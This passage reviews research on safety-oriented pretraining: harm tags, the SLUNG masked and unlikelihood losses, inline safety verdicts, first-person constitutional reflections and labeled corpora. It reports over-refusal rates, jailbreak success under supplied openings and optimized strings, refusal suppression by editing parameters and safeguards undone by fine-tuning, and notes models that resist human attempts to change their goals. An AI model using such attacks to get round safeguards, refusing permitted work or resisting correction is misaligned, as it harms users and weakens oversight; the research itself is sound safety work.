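A model trained on so many warnings and refusals might refuse too often. Maini and colleagues tested SafeLM on 300 harmless requests about controversial subjects and found no such effect, although they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) later reported that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts from *OR-Bench* and *XSTest*. The paper's own models of the same size, trained with written reflections, refused between 13.6% and 17.2%.

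The tags probably aren't the main cause of SafeLM's refusals of harmless prompts. Minder and colleagues kept its pretraining, including the tags, but replaced its post-training with their own. The refusal rate on harmless prompts fell to 17.3%, about the same as for their models. But attacks on the model also succeeded more often, so some of SafeLM's apparent safety may have come from refusing too readily.

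SafeBeam can cause extra refusals because an answer stops if the model writes the warning tag. Sam and colleagues found that with SafeBeam, models that had trained with the tags for longer refused slightly more harmless requests, but more of the answers they gave were helpful. With ordinary decoding, introducing the tags earlier in training slightly reduced refusals.

The accuracy of the tags is a more serious concern. Minder and colleagues used a SafeLM classifier on a different corpus and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, check 975 documents that the classifier had marked as severely harmful. Claude rated only 2.7% of them severely harmful and 61% harmless. The classifier's typical mistakes included marking source code, chemical safety sheets and records of who owns a web address as severely harmful. The check relied on another model's judgment, but domain ownership records are clearly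 not severely harmful. Maini and colleagues had deliberately accepted false alarms to miss less of the harmful text, and they used the higher of two classifiers' scores, which can only have increased the number of false alarms.

A filter with that error rate would have deleted the safety sheets. Tagging keeps them in the corpus, so the model can still learn chemistry from them. But SafeBeam steers away from anything that resembles tagged text, so a wrong tag can still affect what the model writes. The same applies to African American Language and reclaimed slurs, which toxicity classifiers often misjudge. Tagging could let a model learn to understand both, which it might not if they were filtered out. But the model would also learn to associate them with abuse, and would avoid them whenever its developer asked for harmless text.

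## Training a model to read toxic text without learning to write it

A model trained on tagged text still learns to write abuse, and anyone who can supply the bad tag can ask for it. Wang and colleagues' method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), is meant to avoid teaching the model to write abuse. It keeps toxic passages in the corpus but rewards the model only for predicting the harmless text around them, which is easier to predict if the model has understood the abuse.

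### A different loss for risky tokens

In SLUNG, each token xᵢ has a label lᵢ, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it is low-risk. Low-risk tokens add the usual amount to the loss, and a separate function f sets what high-risk tokens add:

L = −Σᵢ [ lᵢ × f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) × log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Wang and colleagues tested two choices of f:

- **Masked:** f(xᵢ) = 0, so a high-risk token adds nothing to the loss.
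- **Unlikelihood:** f(xᵢ) = log(1 − p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)), so a high-risk token adds more to the loss the more probable the model thought it was.

In both versions, the model still reads the high-risk tokens when it predicts later ones.

In the sentence "She called him a SLUR and resigned", SLUR stands for a one-token slur and is the only high-risk token. The table below shows the probabilities a model might give the last three tokens partway through training, and what each token adds to the loss.

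| Token | Probability | Ordinary training | Masked | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUR | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 0.02 |
| and | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| resigned | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Total | | 9.72 | 5.81 | 5.83 |

Suppose the slur's probability rose from 0.02 to 0.5. In ordinary training, its share of the loss would fall from 3.91 to 0.69, so training makes the model more likely to write the slur. With masking, the loss would not change, so training neither encourages nor discourages the slur. With unlikelihood training, the slur's share of the loss would rise from 0.02 to 0.69, so the model becomes less likely to write it. All three methods count "resigned" equally, so they all still train the model to understand the slur.

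The strength of the correction differs too. A model gives every possible token a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the model gives the actual token a probability of p, ordinary training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, and unlikelihood training pushes it down with a strength of p. The slur has a probability of 0.02, so ordinary training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.98, while unlikelihood training pushes it down with a strength of only 0.02. The unlikelihood penalty therefore has little effect on a word until the model becomes likely to write it.

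### Adding toxic Reddit text to OLMo

Wang and colleagues started with a version of OLMo 1B from near the end of its pretraining and trained it on the last 4 billion tokens. OLMo's corpus, Dolma, had already gone through a toxicity filter, so the model had seen little abuse. The researchers replaced about 5% of those 4 billion tokens with 212 million tokens of Reddit documents from 2023 that fail the filter.

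Much of the text in these documents was harmless. A classifier scored each sentence from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted sentences below 0.0001 as harmless and those above 0.99 as definitely toxic. The table shows how they trained each model on harmless sentences, toxic sentences and those in between, and gives each model's perplexity on harmless Reddit text that was not in its training data.

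| Model | Harmless (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless Reddit text only | Predicts | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts | 17.41 |
| Masked | Predicts | Reads only | Reads only | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Predicts | Predicts | Reads, with a penalty | 17.91 |

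The experiment labeled whole sentences, so it was less precise than the worked example. If the classifier had scored "She called him a SLUR and resigned" as toxic, "resigned" would have been labeled high-risk too, and the model could have learned only from the sentences that followed.

The researchers ran each method three times, using a different selection of Reddit text each time. To measure toxic output, they had the models continue 2,000 of Gehman and colleagues' openings and scored the results with Perspective. To measure understanding, they trained linear probes on the models' activations to separate toxic from harmless comments in CivilComments, a collection of public comments that people have rated. They trained each probe on 8,000 comments and tested it on 2,000 new ones.

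Ordinary training on the Reddit documents improved the model's ability to recognize toxicity but made it write much more toxic text. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognized toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model, without that rise in toxic output. The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognizing it. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve recognition, so the improvement came from the toxic sentences rather than familiarity with Reddit.

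SLUNG beat ordinary training on recognition, which is surprising because both models read the same documents. One possible reason is that a model's activations at each token are normally trained to help predict both the next token and later ones. In a masked passage, they are trained only to help predict the harmless text that comes later, which may leave more room to represent what the passage means. Wang and colleagues describe this difference in training but did not test whether it explains the result.

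The advantage lasted through a short round of post-training on 150,000 examples of instructions and answers. All the models got better at recognizing toxicity, and the two SLUNG models still combined high recognition with low toxic output better than the others did.

The researchers also varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, in shorter training runs of a billion tokens. As the amount grew, recognition improved with both ordinary training and masking, but toxic output rose far less with masking. Unlikelihood did well with small amounts of toxic text but compared less favorably with larger amounts. They ran each setting only once.

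These tests are narrower than the words "understand" and "generate" imply. A probe detects whether information about toxicity is present in the activations, but the model may not use that information when a moderator asks whether a comment is abusive. In the output test, the models always chose the most probable next token, so each opening had only one continuation. A model that would write a slur one time in ten could pass that test, though Gehman and colleagues' 25 samples per opening would probably catch it. The Perspective scores, CivilComments and the classifier that labeled the sentences also all depend on Jigsaw's ratings, so they may share the same mistakes.

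The experiment also covered only the end of training for one model with a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues could not afford to pretrain a model from scratch, and they name that as the next step. A model exposed to masked abuse throughout pretraining might learn more from it, or might pick up more of the abuse that the classifier missed.

### What the penalty costs

None of the methods harmed the models' predictions of ordinary Dolma text, where perplexity was 10.82 or 10.83 for every model trained on Reddit documents. On harmless Reddit text, unlikelihood gave a perplexity of 17.91, about 4.5% higher than masking's 17.14. That was still better than the original OLMo, but the model learned less from Reddit than it should have. The penalty may have discouraged ordinary Reddit writing as well as abuse.

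False labels are a bigger problem for unlikelihood than for masking. The classifier might wrongly flag a sentence containing "in the end", where the model gives "end" a probability of 0.6. Masking would only skip that token, but unlikelihood would push its score down with a strength of 0.6, thirty times the push against the slur in the earlier example. When Wang and colleagues tried penalizing the possibly toxic sentences too, the model got slightly worse, so they limited the penalty to sentences scoring above 0.99. The two versions of SLUNG therefore differ both in their loss and in which sentences they treat as high-risk.

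*Surprise Masking* (2026), which used token masking to keep private data out of models, found that masking more harmless tokens generally made the models less useful.

Coalson and colleagues use a harsher penalty. Their loss adds log p for each toxic token, which pushes the token's score down with a strength of 1 − p, or 0.98 for the slur. They report that the resulting models did not encode toxicity in their activations at all, which they consider an advantage because it made the models harder to attack. But the lack of encoding could be a defect for a developer who wants a model to recognize abuse. Unlikelihood did not have this effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because its push weakens as a word becomes less likely.

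### Facts about people the model doesn't name

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues labeled single words instead of whole sentences. They were interested in copyrighted material, which a developer might want a model to know about but not reproduce. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, and marked only the authors' names as high-risk. They trained the model on the answers alone, then asked it the questions and had GPT-4o grade the replies.

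| Model | Replies containing a name | Fully correct | Some correct new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original OLMo often used names because it copied them from the questions. The SLUNG models rarely used names and often wrote "he" or "she" instead, even with masking, which never penalized them for using a name. They answered far more questions correctly than the original OLMo, but gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the model with ordinary training.

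A developer may want a model to know what a slur means without writing it unprompted. If the developer labeled only the headword in the dictionary entry "SLUR, noun, offensive: a member of GROUP", the model could still learn from the definition. Labeling the whole entry would remove the reward for predicting the definition. In Rathi and Radford's experiments with medical text, models trained that way could recognize the subject but knew little about it.

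A model that had learned from narrow labels to avoid writing a slur might also omit it when asked for a transcript or translation that should include it. The TOFU experiment did not include such requests.

### If the classifier mistakes dialect for abuse

Wang and colleagues did not test SLUNG on African American Language (AAL), so its effect there can only be inferred. They used a classifier that Dolma's developers had trained on Jigsaw's rated comments. According to *Dolma* (2024), the developers checked the classifier for bias by comparing its scores for comments from different countries' Reddit forums. That comparison would not reveal a bias against AAL within the United States, and Deas and colleagues found such a bias in the toxicity classifier they tested.

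Suppose the classifier wrongly flags the harmless sentence "He running late again". Deleting it would leave the model nothing to learn from. With masking, the model could use the sentence to predict the next one, but it would get no practice at predicting "running" after "He", which is how it would learn this feature of AAL grammar. Unlikelihood training would teach the model to avoid the construction, with the strongest penalty when the model had learned to expect it. Across many such sentences, this penalty could leave the model worse at predicting AAL than deleting them would.

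*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes the same danger in a method that penalizes medical text during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi write that when their classifier wrongly selects useful text, the model trains against it, but they did not measure how much harm this does.

The classifier can also miss abuse, and the model then trains to write it. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. In their larger models, flagging more text made up for a weak classifier, but the models did somewhat worse on other subjects. Wang and colleagues similarly masked everything that scored above 0.0001, which catches more abuse than a higher threshold would but probably also masks more harmless AAL.

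### Follow-up work in 2026

Several later studies use masks, markers or penalties, though on text other than abuse. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined what a model learns from a token that it reads but does not have to predict. They replaced about 10% of the words in a corpus with plausible wrong ones, which made the models worse at predicting clean text. Masking the loss on the wrong words repaired none of the damage, because the models still learned to use them to predict later words. Adding a marker to each wrong word repaired about 40% of the damage.

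SLUNG is meant to let a model learn from masked text, but the model can learn the wrong thing. If an abusive post repeats a stereotype and a politely worded reply agrees with it, the model still learns to predict agreement even when the post is masked. A developer could both mask and tag the post, though Yuan and colleagues compared the two techniques without combining them.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) did nearly the reverse of SLUNG. They put a marker before hazardous sentences about biology and masked only the marker, so the model learned to predict the sentences. They then trained it to give harmful answers after the marker and to refuse without it. It refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while a model trained only to refuse refused 97. Across 24 training runs, the models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous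 questions (a correlation of 0.54).

This result challenges SLUNG, since it suggests that a model may refuse more precisely when it is able to give the answer. However, the result may not apply to offensive language, because recognizing an insult may not take the detailed knowledge needed to tell hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Like other tags, the marker offers protection only while the company keeps the model's weights private.

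Wang and colleagues argue that a model that never learned to write abuse should be harder to corrupt than one whose developer suppressed the abuse afterward, but they did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from medical text. Restoring medical ability to Rathi and Radford's largest masked model took about three times as much fine-tuning text as restoring it to a model that had unlearned medicine after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with their penalty in a model of about a billion parameters, and undoing the combination took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. Even the larger figure is only 0.010% of the pretraining text. A model would probably need less text to relearn abuse than medicine, since abuse requires little special knowledge.

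## Adding written safety judgments to training documents

Tags and masks mark harmful text but, unlike a dictionary's usage notes, don't explain what is wrong with it. In 2026 two research teams tried something closer to a usage note by inserting written reflections on safety into training documents. They trained models to predict these reflections along with the rest of the text, so that the models practiced judging a passage as well as continuing it.

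### A verdict every hundred words

The simpler version comes from *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that trained models on 4chan posts. A program splits each document into segments of at most 100 words, keeping sentences whole where it can. A small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, classifies each segment, and the program writes "Safe" after it, or "Unsafe" with a category such as "Violent". After an unsafe verdict, the program also adds an end-of-text token, so the model learns to stop there.

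The researchers put the same verdicts into their post-training examples, so the finished model writes a verdict on a request before answering it, then writes one on its own answer every hundred words or so. Unlike SafeLM's randomly placed tags, each verdict refers to the segment just before it and works with ordinary decoding.

Labels this short leave out most of what a usage note would explain. One of the paper's examples is an old account of a debate about war against Native Americans, in which some speakers say "the Indian" is as simple and harmless as a young child. The classifier labeled that passage "Controversial: Unethical Acts" and the next one, which mentions scalping, "Violent". Neither label shows that the speakers are demeaning a people, or that the writer is only reporting their views. The example comes from a variant of the method in which a second model adds a hint about what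 comes next. One hint refers to "a savage's lack of society", so the annotation itself added a demeaning word to the corpus.

### What the verdicts changed

Li and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They added verdicts to the pretraining text, the post-training examples, both or neither. The table shows attack success rates on three tests. In the first, the tester supplies the opening of a harmful answer. The other two add optimized strings of characters to harmful requests from two collections.

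| Verdicts added to | Supplied openings | Strings, first collection | Strings, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Adding verdicts only to the pretraining text didn't help, probably because ordinary post-training taught the model to answer without them. But when the post-training examples also had verdicts, adding them to the pretraining text lowered the remaining attack success by 41% to 79%.

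Pretraining with verdicts also made the models better at recognizing harmful answers. The model that saw verdicts only in post-training caught 80.4% of harmful answers, while the one that saw verdicts in both stages caught 91.2%. But the share of alarms that were false also rose, from about 2% to 5%. The model that saw verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size, though it was still behind at 4 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that annotating only the last part of the corpus may be enough for larger models.

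Adding the verdicts reduced general ability only slightly. The model trained on them averaged 46.8% on six standard tests, compared with 47.6% for the ordinary model, and it gave helpful answers to slightly more everyday requests (96.0%, compared with 93.7%).

Frequent verdicts worked better than rare ones. In smaller models with 360 million parameters, attacks with supplied openings succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words, 27% with one every 200 and 39% with one every 300. The rate fell to 33% at 1,000 words, so wider spacing didn't always do worse, but the shortest spacing did best on all three tests. Korbak and colleagues had also found that tagging sentences worked better than tagging whole documents.

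### Unsafe answers from safe text

Deletion can fail even if the filter makes no mistakes, because a model may work out harmful answers from harmless text. To show this, Li and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld, a collection of statements about 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 invented effects. A statement that drug B leads to heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, but the reverse, naming drug B as a way to cause heart failure, counts as harmful.

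The researchers trained small models on different versions of this collection and taught all of them to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, first with a supplied opening and then after further training on harmless examples.

| Training text | Supplied opening | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
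| Every mention of a harmful effect deleted | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Harmful statements deleted and verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first model's training data contained no harmful statements. But it included the side effects, and the safe examples trained the model to reason from an effect back to a drug, so it could still infer what had been deleted. Deleting the side effects as well solved that problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. The model with verdicts scored 75.00%.

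Some of that fall was inevitable because the accuracy test included questions about side effects, the facts the researchers had deleted. The test had three kinds of question, and if they counted equally, getting every side-effect question wrong would alone have lowered the score to about 49%. The loss still matters to a patient who asks whether a drug is dangerous. Like information about side effects, the definition of a slur can help or harm, because a reader can use it either to avoid the word or to choose it.

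The harmful statements were also removed from the training data of the model with verdicts, so the experiment doesn't compare labeling with deletion. It shows that labeling can make up for what a narrow deletion misses. MedSafetyWorld also has an exact rule for what is harmful, which web text lacks. On a combined set of safety tests, Qwen3Guard correctly classified 98.2% of unsafe requests but only 62.6% of safe ones. It did better overall on answers, which are more like the text of a document, correctly classifying 91.3% of the unsafe ones and 96.4% of the safe ones.

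### Reflections in the first person

Minder and colleagues wrote reflections that read much more like usage notes. They began with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects from privacy to animal welfare. A language model read each chosen document up to a random point, then wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing any articles that applied. The reflections averaged 53 tokens. The researchers added them to about 10% of documents, which included everything that SafeLM's classifier had scored 3 or higher for harm and an equal amount of harmless text. One short sentence was enough for the harmless text. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the training text.

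The article on hate speech nearly distinguishes use from mention. "Slurs used to attack" violate it, while documenting hate critically and teaching about it are legitimate. But the model that wrote the reflections was instructed to cite this article for "even a single slur in passing". The insult, the news quotation, the birthday greeting and the dictionary entry from the first section would therefore all get the same citation, and only the wording around the citation could distinguish them.

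The instructions do call for a tone that reflects whether the text endorses harm or reports it. The constitution doesn't mention reclaimed slurs. Separate guidelines suggest asking whether a reasonable member of the targeted group would feel attacked. By that test, the birthday greeting should be acceptable if the model can tell who is speaking.

During training, the model learns to predict both the document and the reflection. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ and a reflection r₁ to rₘ inserted after token x_k, the loss is

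L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − Σⱼ log p(rⱼ | x₁, …, x_k, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

The first sum is the ordinary loss for the document. It doesn't include the reflection because the researchers prevented the model from using it to predict the rest of the document. The model is therefore trained to continue an abusive thread just as it would be without labels, but it is also trained to comment on the thread in a second voice.

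The same special token introduces every reflection and, later, the assistant's answers. This design follows a theory from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). *The Persona Selection Model* proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, a developer can prepare a suitable character before post-training. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested presenting training text as the experience of a single reader, with openings such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*".

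### Reflections early, late or not at all

Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, and five versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Every version had the same post-training, in which the assistant answered in the same first-person voice as the reflections. One test described a situation and offered four courses of action, only one of which agreed with the constitution. The table gives the smaller models' scores on this test, where guessing would score 25%.

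| Version | Documents scored as harmful | Reflections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Kept | None | 26% |
| Filtered | Excluded from the loss | None | 30% |
| Late | Kept | Final stage of pretraining | 28% |
| Early | Kept | Throughout pretraining | 37% |
| Early and late | Kept | Throughout, then repeated at the end | 36% |

At the larger size, the early model scored 66.7% and the unfiltered model 55.2%. On the hardest third of the questions, the early model led the unfiltered one by about 18 points and the late one by 14.

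A second test used moral dilemmas that the researchers had neither written nor trained for. In one, an AI discovers that someone has faked the results of a trial for a life-saving drug, and must either report or hide it. The larger early model chose the risky option 18 points less often than the unfiltered model. Neither filtering nor late reflections produced this improvement. Among the smaller models, the early version's advantage was only 2 points, so the benefit may grow with scale, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

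The models ranked differently in attack tests. All three versions with reflections resisted attacks better than the unfiltered and filtered models, but adding reflections late worked at least as well as adding them early. A developer worried only about attacks could apparently wait until the end of pretraining to add them.

Filtering did little to improve the models' choices or their resistance to attack in this study. That doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that filters reduce toxic writing, because Minder and colleagues didn't test how often their models wrote abuse. They had the models choose between fixed options, since models this small often hedged or refused when they could answer freely.

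Most of the advantage appeared only after post-training in the matching voice. At the end of pretraining, the early model scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the unfiltered one 49.3%, a gap that could easily be chance. When post-training used ordinary assistant answers instead of the matching voice, the early-and-late model's average attack success rate was 39% rather than 12%. Similarly, Li and colleagues' pretraining verdicts were useless until post-training used verdicts too.

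Some of what the model learned from the reflections carried over without post-training examples. For each of five articles, one at a time, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited it. On requests where the article was relevant, the early model still cited it about a fifth as often as it had with the full set, while the unfiltered model never cited it.

A reader of the team's preliminary post on the forum LessWrong, *Synthetic persona pretraining alignment from token zero*, asked whether the gap between early and late reflections was statistically significant. The full paper gives confidence intervals, but they account only for the choice of test questions, not for how much the scores would change if the team trained the same model again.

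### Would a neutral label be enough?

Dictionary labels are impersonal and don't commit the reader to anything. Minder and colleagues tested a similar style by rewriting their reflections in the third person, with the same substance and citations. The resulting model did about as well on the constitution test as one trained with no reflections. A model trained with short summaries of the documents in place of the reflections did no better. Both models resisted attacks slightly better than the unfiltered model.

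Moving the reflections to the end of each document clearly lowered the constitution score, even though a reflection there could cover the whole text. Adding them only to harmful documents, or only to harmless ones, weakened both the constitution score and resistance to attack. Training apparently needs to include examples of text that deserves no criticism.

These results suggest that a neutral label would do little to change how a model behaves, but the comparison favored first-person reflections. The post-training answers were all in the first person, and the researchers had already shown that reflections work best when post-training matches them. Third-person reflections might do better with matching post-training. The researchers also ran these comparisons only on the smaller model, whose best score was 12 points above guessing, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

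The test also measured conduct, whereas a dictionary label is meant to convey knowledge. A model could learn from a third-person note that a word demeans people and still choose badly in a dilemma about privacy. Li and colleagues' verdicts, which are as impersonal as a dictionary label, did improve recognition. A neutral label may therefore be enough to teach a model what is offensive, and first-person wording may be needed only to shape how the assistant acts on that knowledge.

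### Whose values the reflections carry

Minder and colleagues wrote their constitution with the help of AI agents, drawing closely on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Another AI model then applied it to 51 million documents. Under the guidelines, that model should avoid moralizing and describe disagreements on contested political questions without taking a side, but a single team decided which questions counted as contested.

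Dictionary editors have similar power, but they are supposed to report how other people react to a word, and readers can use citations to prove them wrong. A first-person reflection is written as the assistant's own opinion. If Merriam-Webster's editors had written such reflections in 1934, when they considered the slur for Native Americans harmless, a model trained on them would have learned the editors' opinion as its own.

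One partial remedy is to record where a judgment comes from. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asks crowdworkers to explain, as they rate a text, which parts of their own background shaped the rating. The paper argues that such records could make value judgments traceable and reveal overlooked views. When a sentence contains a slur, it would help to know whether the person who rated it harmless belonged to the group the slur targets. A language model that writes a reflection has no such background to report.

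Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that committing to values from the first token is difficult, and that customers may prefer a neutral base model they can adapt to their own purposes. But they argue that a base model trained on unaligned text isn't neutral, because it absorbs whatever values the text contains. C4, for example, was shaped partly by Shutterstock's word list. However, replacing a word list is easier than retraining a model whose character depends on a particular constitution.

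Firmly held values could also make a model harder to correct. In a LessWrong discussion, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, one participant raised the possibility that this kind of training produces a paranoid character, which would be more deeply rooted than one added later. Another replied that there was no empirical evidence for this. Minder and colleagues did find one small warning sign. The unfiltered model did best on dilemmas about resisting human attempts to change an AI's behavior or goals, even though the early model beat it in most categories.

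### What survives later training

When companies train their models on new material, they can undo the effects of earlier training. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All the models then did worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, though those with early reflections still scored higher than the others. Every version also became much less resistant to attack. On one set of plain harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training brought the rate back to about 2%.

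After further training on harmful examples, Li and colleagues' model had an attack success rate of 7%, while the ordinary model and SafeLM both exceeded 75%. To get that result, the researchers mixed about 30 of their own examples into the new training data and made every answer begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, the rate was 79.5%. So the verdicts, like tags, mainly protect models that a company runs itself.

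Other work on adding value-laden text gives mixed results on how long the effect lasts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model late in pretraining on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model taught through instructions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after post-training on 5,000 unrelated examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding favorable text about AI throughout pretraining improved the behavior of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and that the improvement lasted through post-training. Adding more text, and adding it earlier, may make the effect last longer, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

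### Clearer knowledge of harm

A model that represents harm clearly may also be easier to make harmful. Minder and colleagues call this possibility the alignment paradox and suggest it as an explanation for one of their results. They altered each finished model's parameters to suppress refusals, then repeated the attack tests. Every version became vulnerable, and the versions with reflections lost the most resistance.

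They also started with the lowest attack success rates, which left the most room for an increase, so the result is weak evidence for the paradox. The models with early reflections stayed ahead on the constitution test and the dilemmas after the change. The idea is still plausible, because a clearer representation of toxicity in the 4chan experiment let researchers steer a model away from abuse more effectively, and someone who controls the model could steer it toward abuse instead.

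### Slurs and dialect

Neither study measured how its models handle slurs, including reclaimed ones, or African American Language (AAL). Li and colleagues' tests concern harmful requests and answers in general, and their corpus, FineWeb-Edu, contains almost no AAL. Minder and colleagues used a broader web collection, but their tests cover moral choices, attacks, needless refusals and general ability.

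The omission matters because a mistaken reflection could do more damage than a mistaken tag. A wrong tag on the birthday greeting trains the model to avoid similar sentences, while a reflection that calls the greeting hateful trains it to make that accusation in the same voice it will later use with people who talk that way.

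## What an annotated training corpus would require

Tags, masks and reflections all depend on first judging which text is harmful. In most of the experiments, one classifier made that judgment by giving each sentence or document a single score. Labeling a corpus the way dictionaries label words would require more information, such as whom an offensive word targets and whether anyone is using it against them. Several corpora already have simpler labels, which give some idea of how accurate fuller labels could be and what they would cost.

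### Corpora that already carry labels

*RedPajama* (2024) describes RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 113 billion documents in five languages. Its developers attached measurements to each document instead of removing any for being offensive, and left the filtering to whoever trains a model. One measurement counts matches with Shutterstock's list of banned words, and another marks websites on the University of Toulouse's blocklist. A developer can reproduce C4's rule by dropping every page with a match, or drop only pages with many matches. But the count doesn't record which words matched, so a page with one slur gets the same count as a page that mentions sex once.

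eBay used these measurements to train its LiLiuM models for online shopping. According to *LiLiuM* (2024), its engineers chose some of them and set thresholds to imitate RefinedWeb's filter as closely as they could. The labels had left the decision open, and eBay decided to delete.

OSCAR 22.01, another multilingual web corpus, flags adult websites using the same Toulouse blocklist. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) calls such flags "non-destructive filters", since users can ignore or correct them. The developers read the first 100 French pages flagged as adult and found that 23 weren't sexually explicit, including two from LGBTQ sites. Most of these mistakes involved sites that didn't belong on the blocklist, perhaps because their addresses had once hosted pornography. The flag also covered 1,063 pages from the French gay magazine *Têtu*, about 3% of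 all the flagged French pages. GlotCC, a corpus of minority languages, leaves the removal of adult sites to users, mainly because of the blocklist's false alarms (*GlotCC*, 2024).

Dolma's developers labeled text to delete it. Their software lets users choose the unit of text, how to score it, and whether to delete a high-scoring unit or replace it with a marker. The developers scored single sentences for hate and sexual content and deleted those above a threshold. *Dolma* reports that a threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Models trained with the stricter threshold generally did better on tests, but the team chose the lenient one to keep enough text. People who download Dolma can't reverse that choice because the dataset doesn't include the deleted sentences.

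PleIAs, a French company, has designed labels for a model to read. Its Common Corpus consists largely of books and periodicals that are out of copyright, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, had a language model score 2 million passages in nine languages. Each passage got a score from 0 to 3 for violence and for discrimination by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. The researchers then trained a small classifier, Celadon, to imitate the scores. Their plan for each passage depends on the total:

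- A passage with a total of 4 to 6, or a single score of 3, gets a content warning that explains what may be harmful about it.
- A language model rewrites a passage with a total of 7 or more to remove the toxicity.
- Other passages stay as they are.

The model that writes the warnings isn't given Celadon's scores, and it can label a passage non-toxic after all. The researchers keep those labels in the corpus too. They avoided heavy deletion partly because out-of-copyright text is scarce and hard to replace. But *Common Corpus* (2025) describes Celadon's role as filtering harmful content before release, so it is unclear how much of the published text has warnings.

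A usage label needs to capture both a passage's vocabulary and its meaning. The people who scored PleIAs' first examples deliberately ignored slurs so that the labels would reflect only meaning, while RedPajama-V2's count includes words without regard to their meaning.

Museums and archives have concentrated on individual words. DE-BIAS, an EU-funded project, worked with community groups on a vocabulary of contentious terms in five languages. Its software flags those terms in catalog descriptions, and each institution decides whether to reword them. The Contentious Contexts Corpus (ConConCor) consists of extracts from old Dutch newspapers. Experts and crowdworkers judged whether a marked term was contentious in each one, so the same word could get different labels in different extracts. Neither project was meant for training chatbots, but they provide explanations of why a word is contentious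 (DE-BIAS) and judgments of its use in context (ConConCor), which web corpora lack.

### Pages that report hate

Newspapers and websites quote many hateful statements that they don't endorse. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a study by Microsoft researchers, gives such pages their own label. It classifies each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. A topical page discusses the harm, as a history of race riots does, while a toxic page promotes it. The table shows the results for hate and violence in samples of a million pages from each corpus.

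| Corpus | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| C4 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| FineWeb | 3.5% | 0.3% |

In FineWeb, pages that discuss hate and violence outnumber pages that promote them by almost 12 to 1. A filter that mistook even a tenth of the discussion pages for promotion would remove more pages that discuss hate and violence than pages that promote them.

The researchers' own method made that mistake fairly often. They wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o and tested it on 491 pages that two experts had labeled. The experts had also marked 73% of the pages it marked as toxic for hate and violence, and it found 61% of the pages they had marked. The researchers then trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's labels, because it would be practical to run on a whole corpus. GPT-4o had also marked 59% of the pages the smaller model marked, and the smaller model found 44% of the pages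 GPT-4o had marked. These last two figures don't count the mistakes the smaller model copied from GPT-4o's labels.

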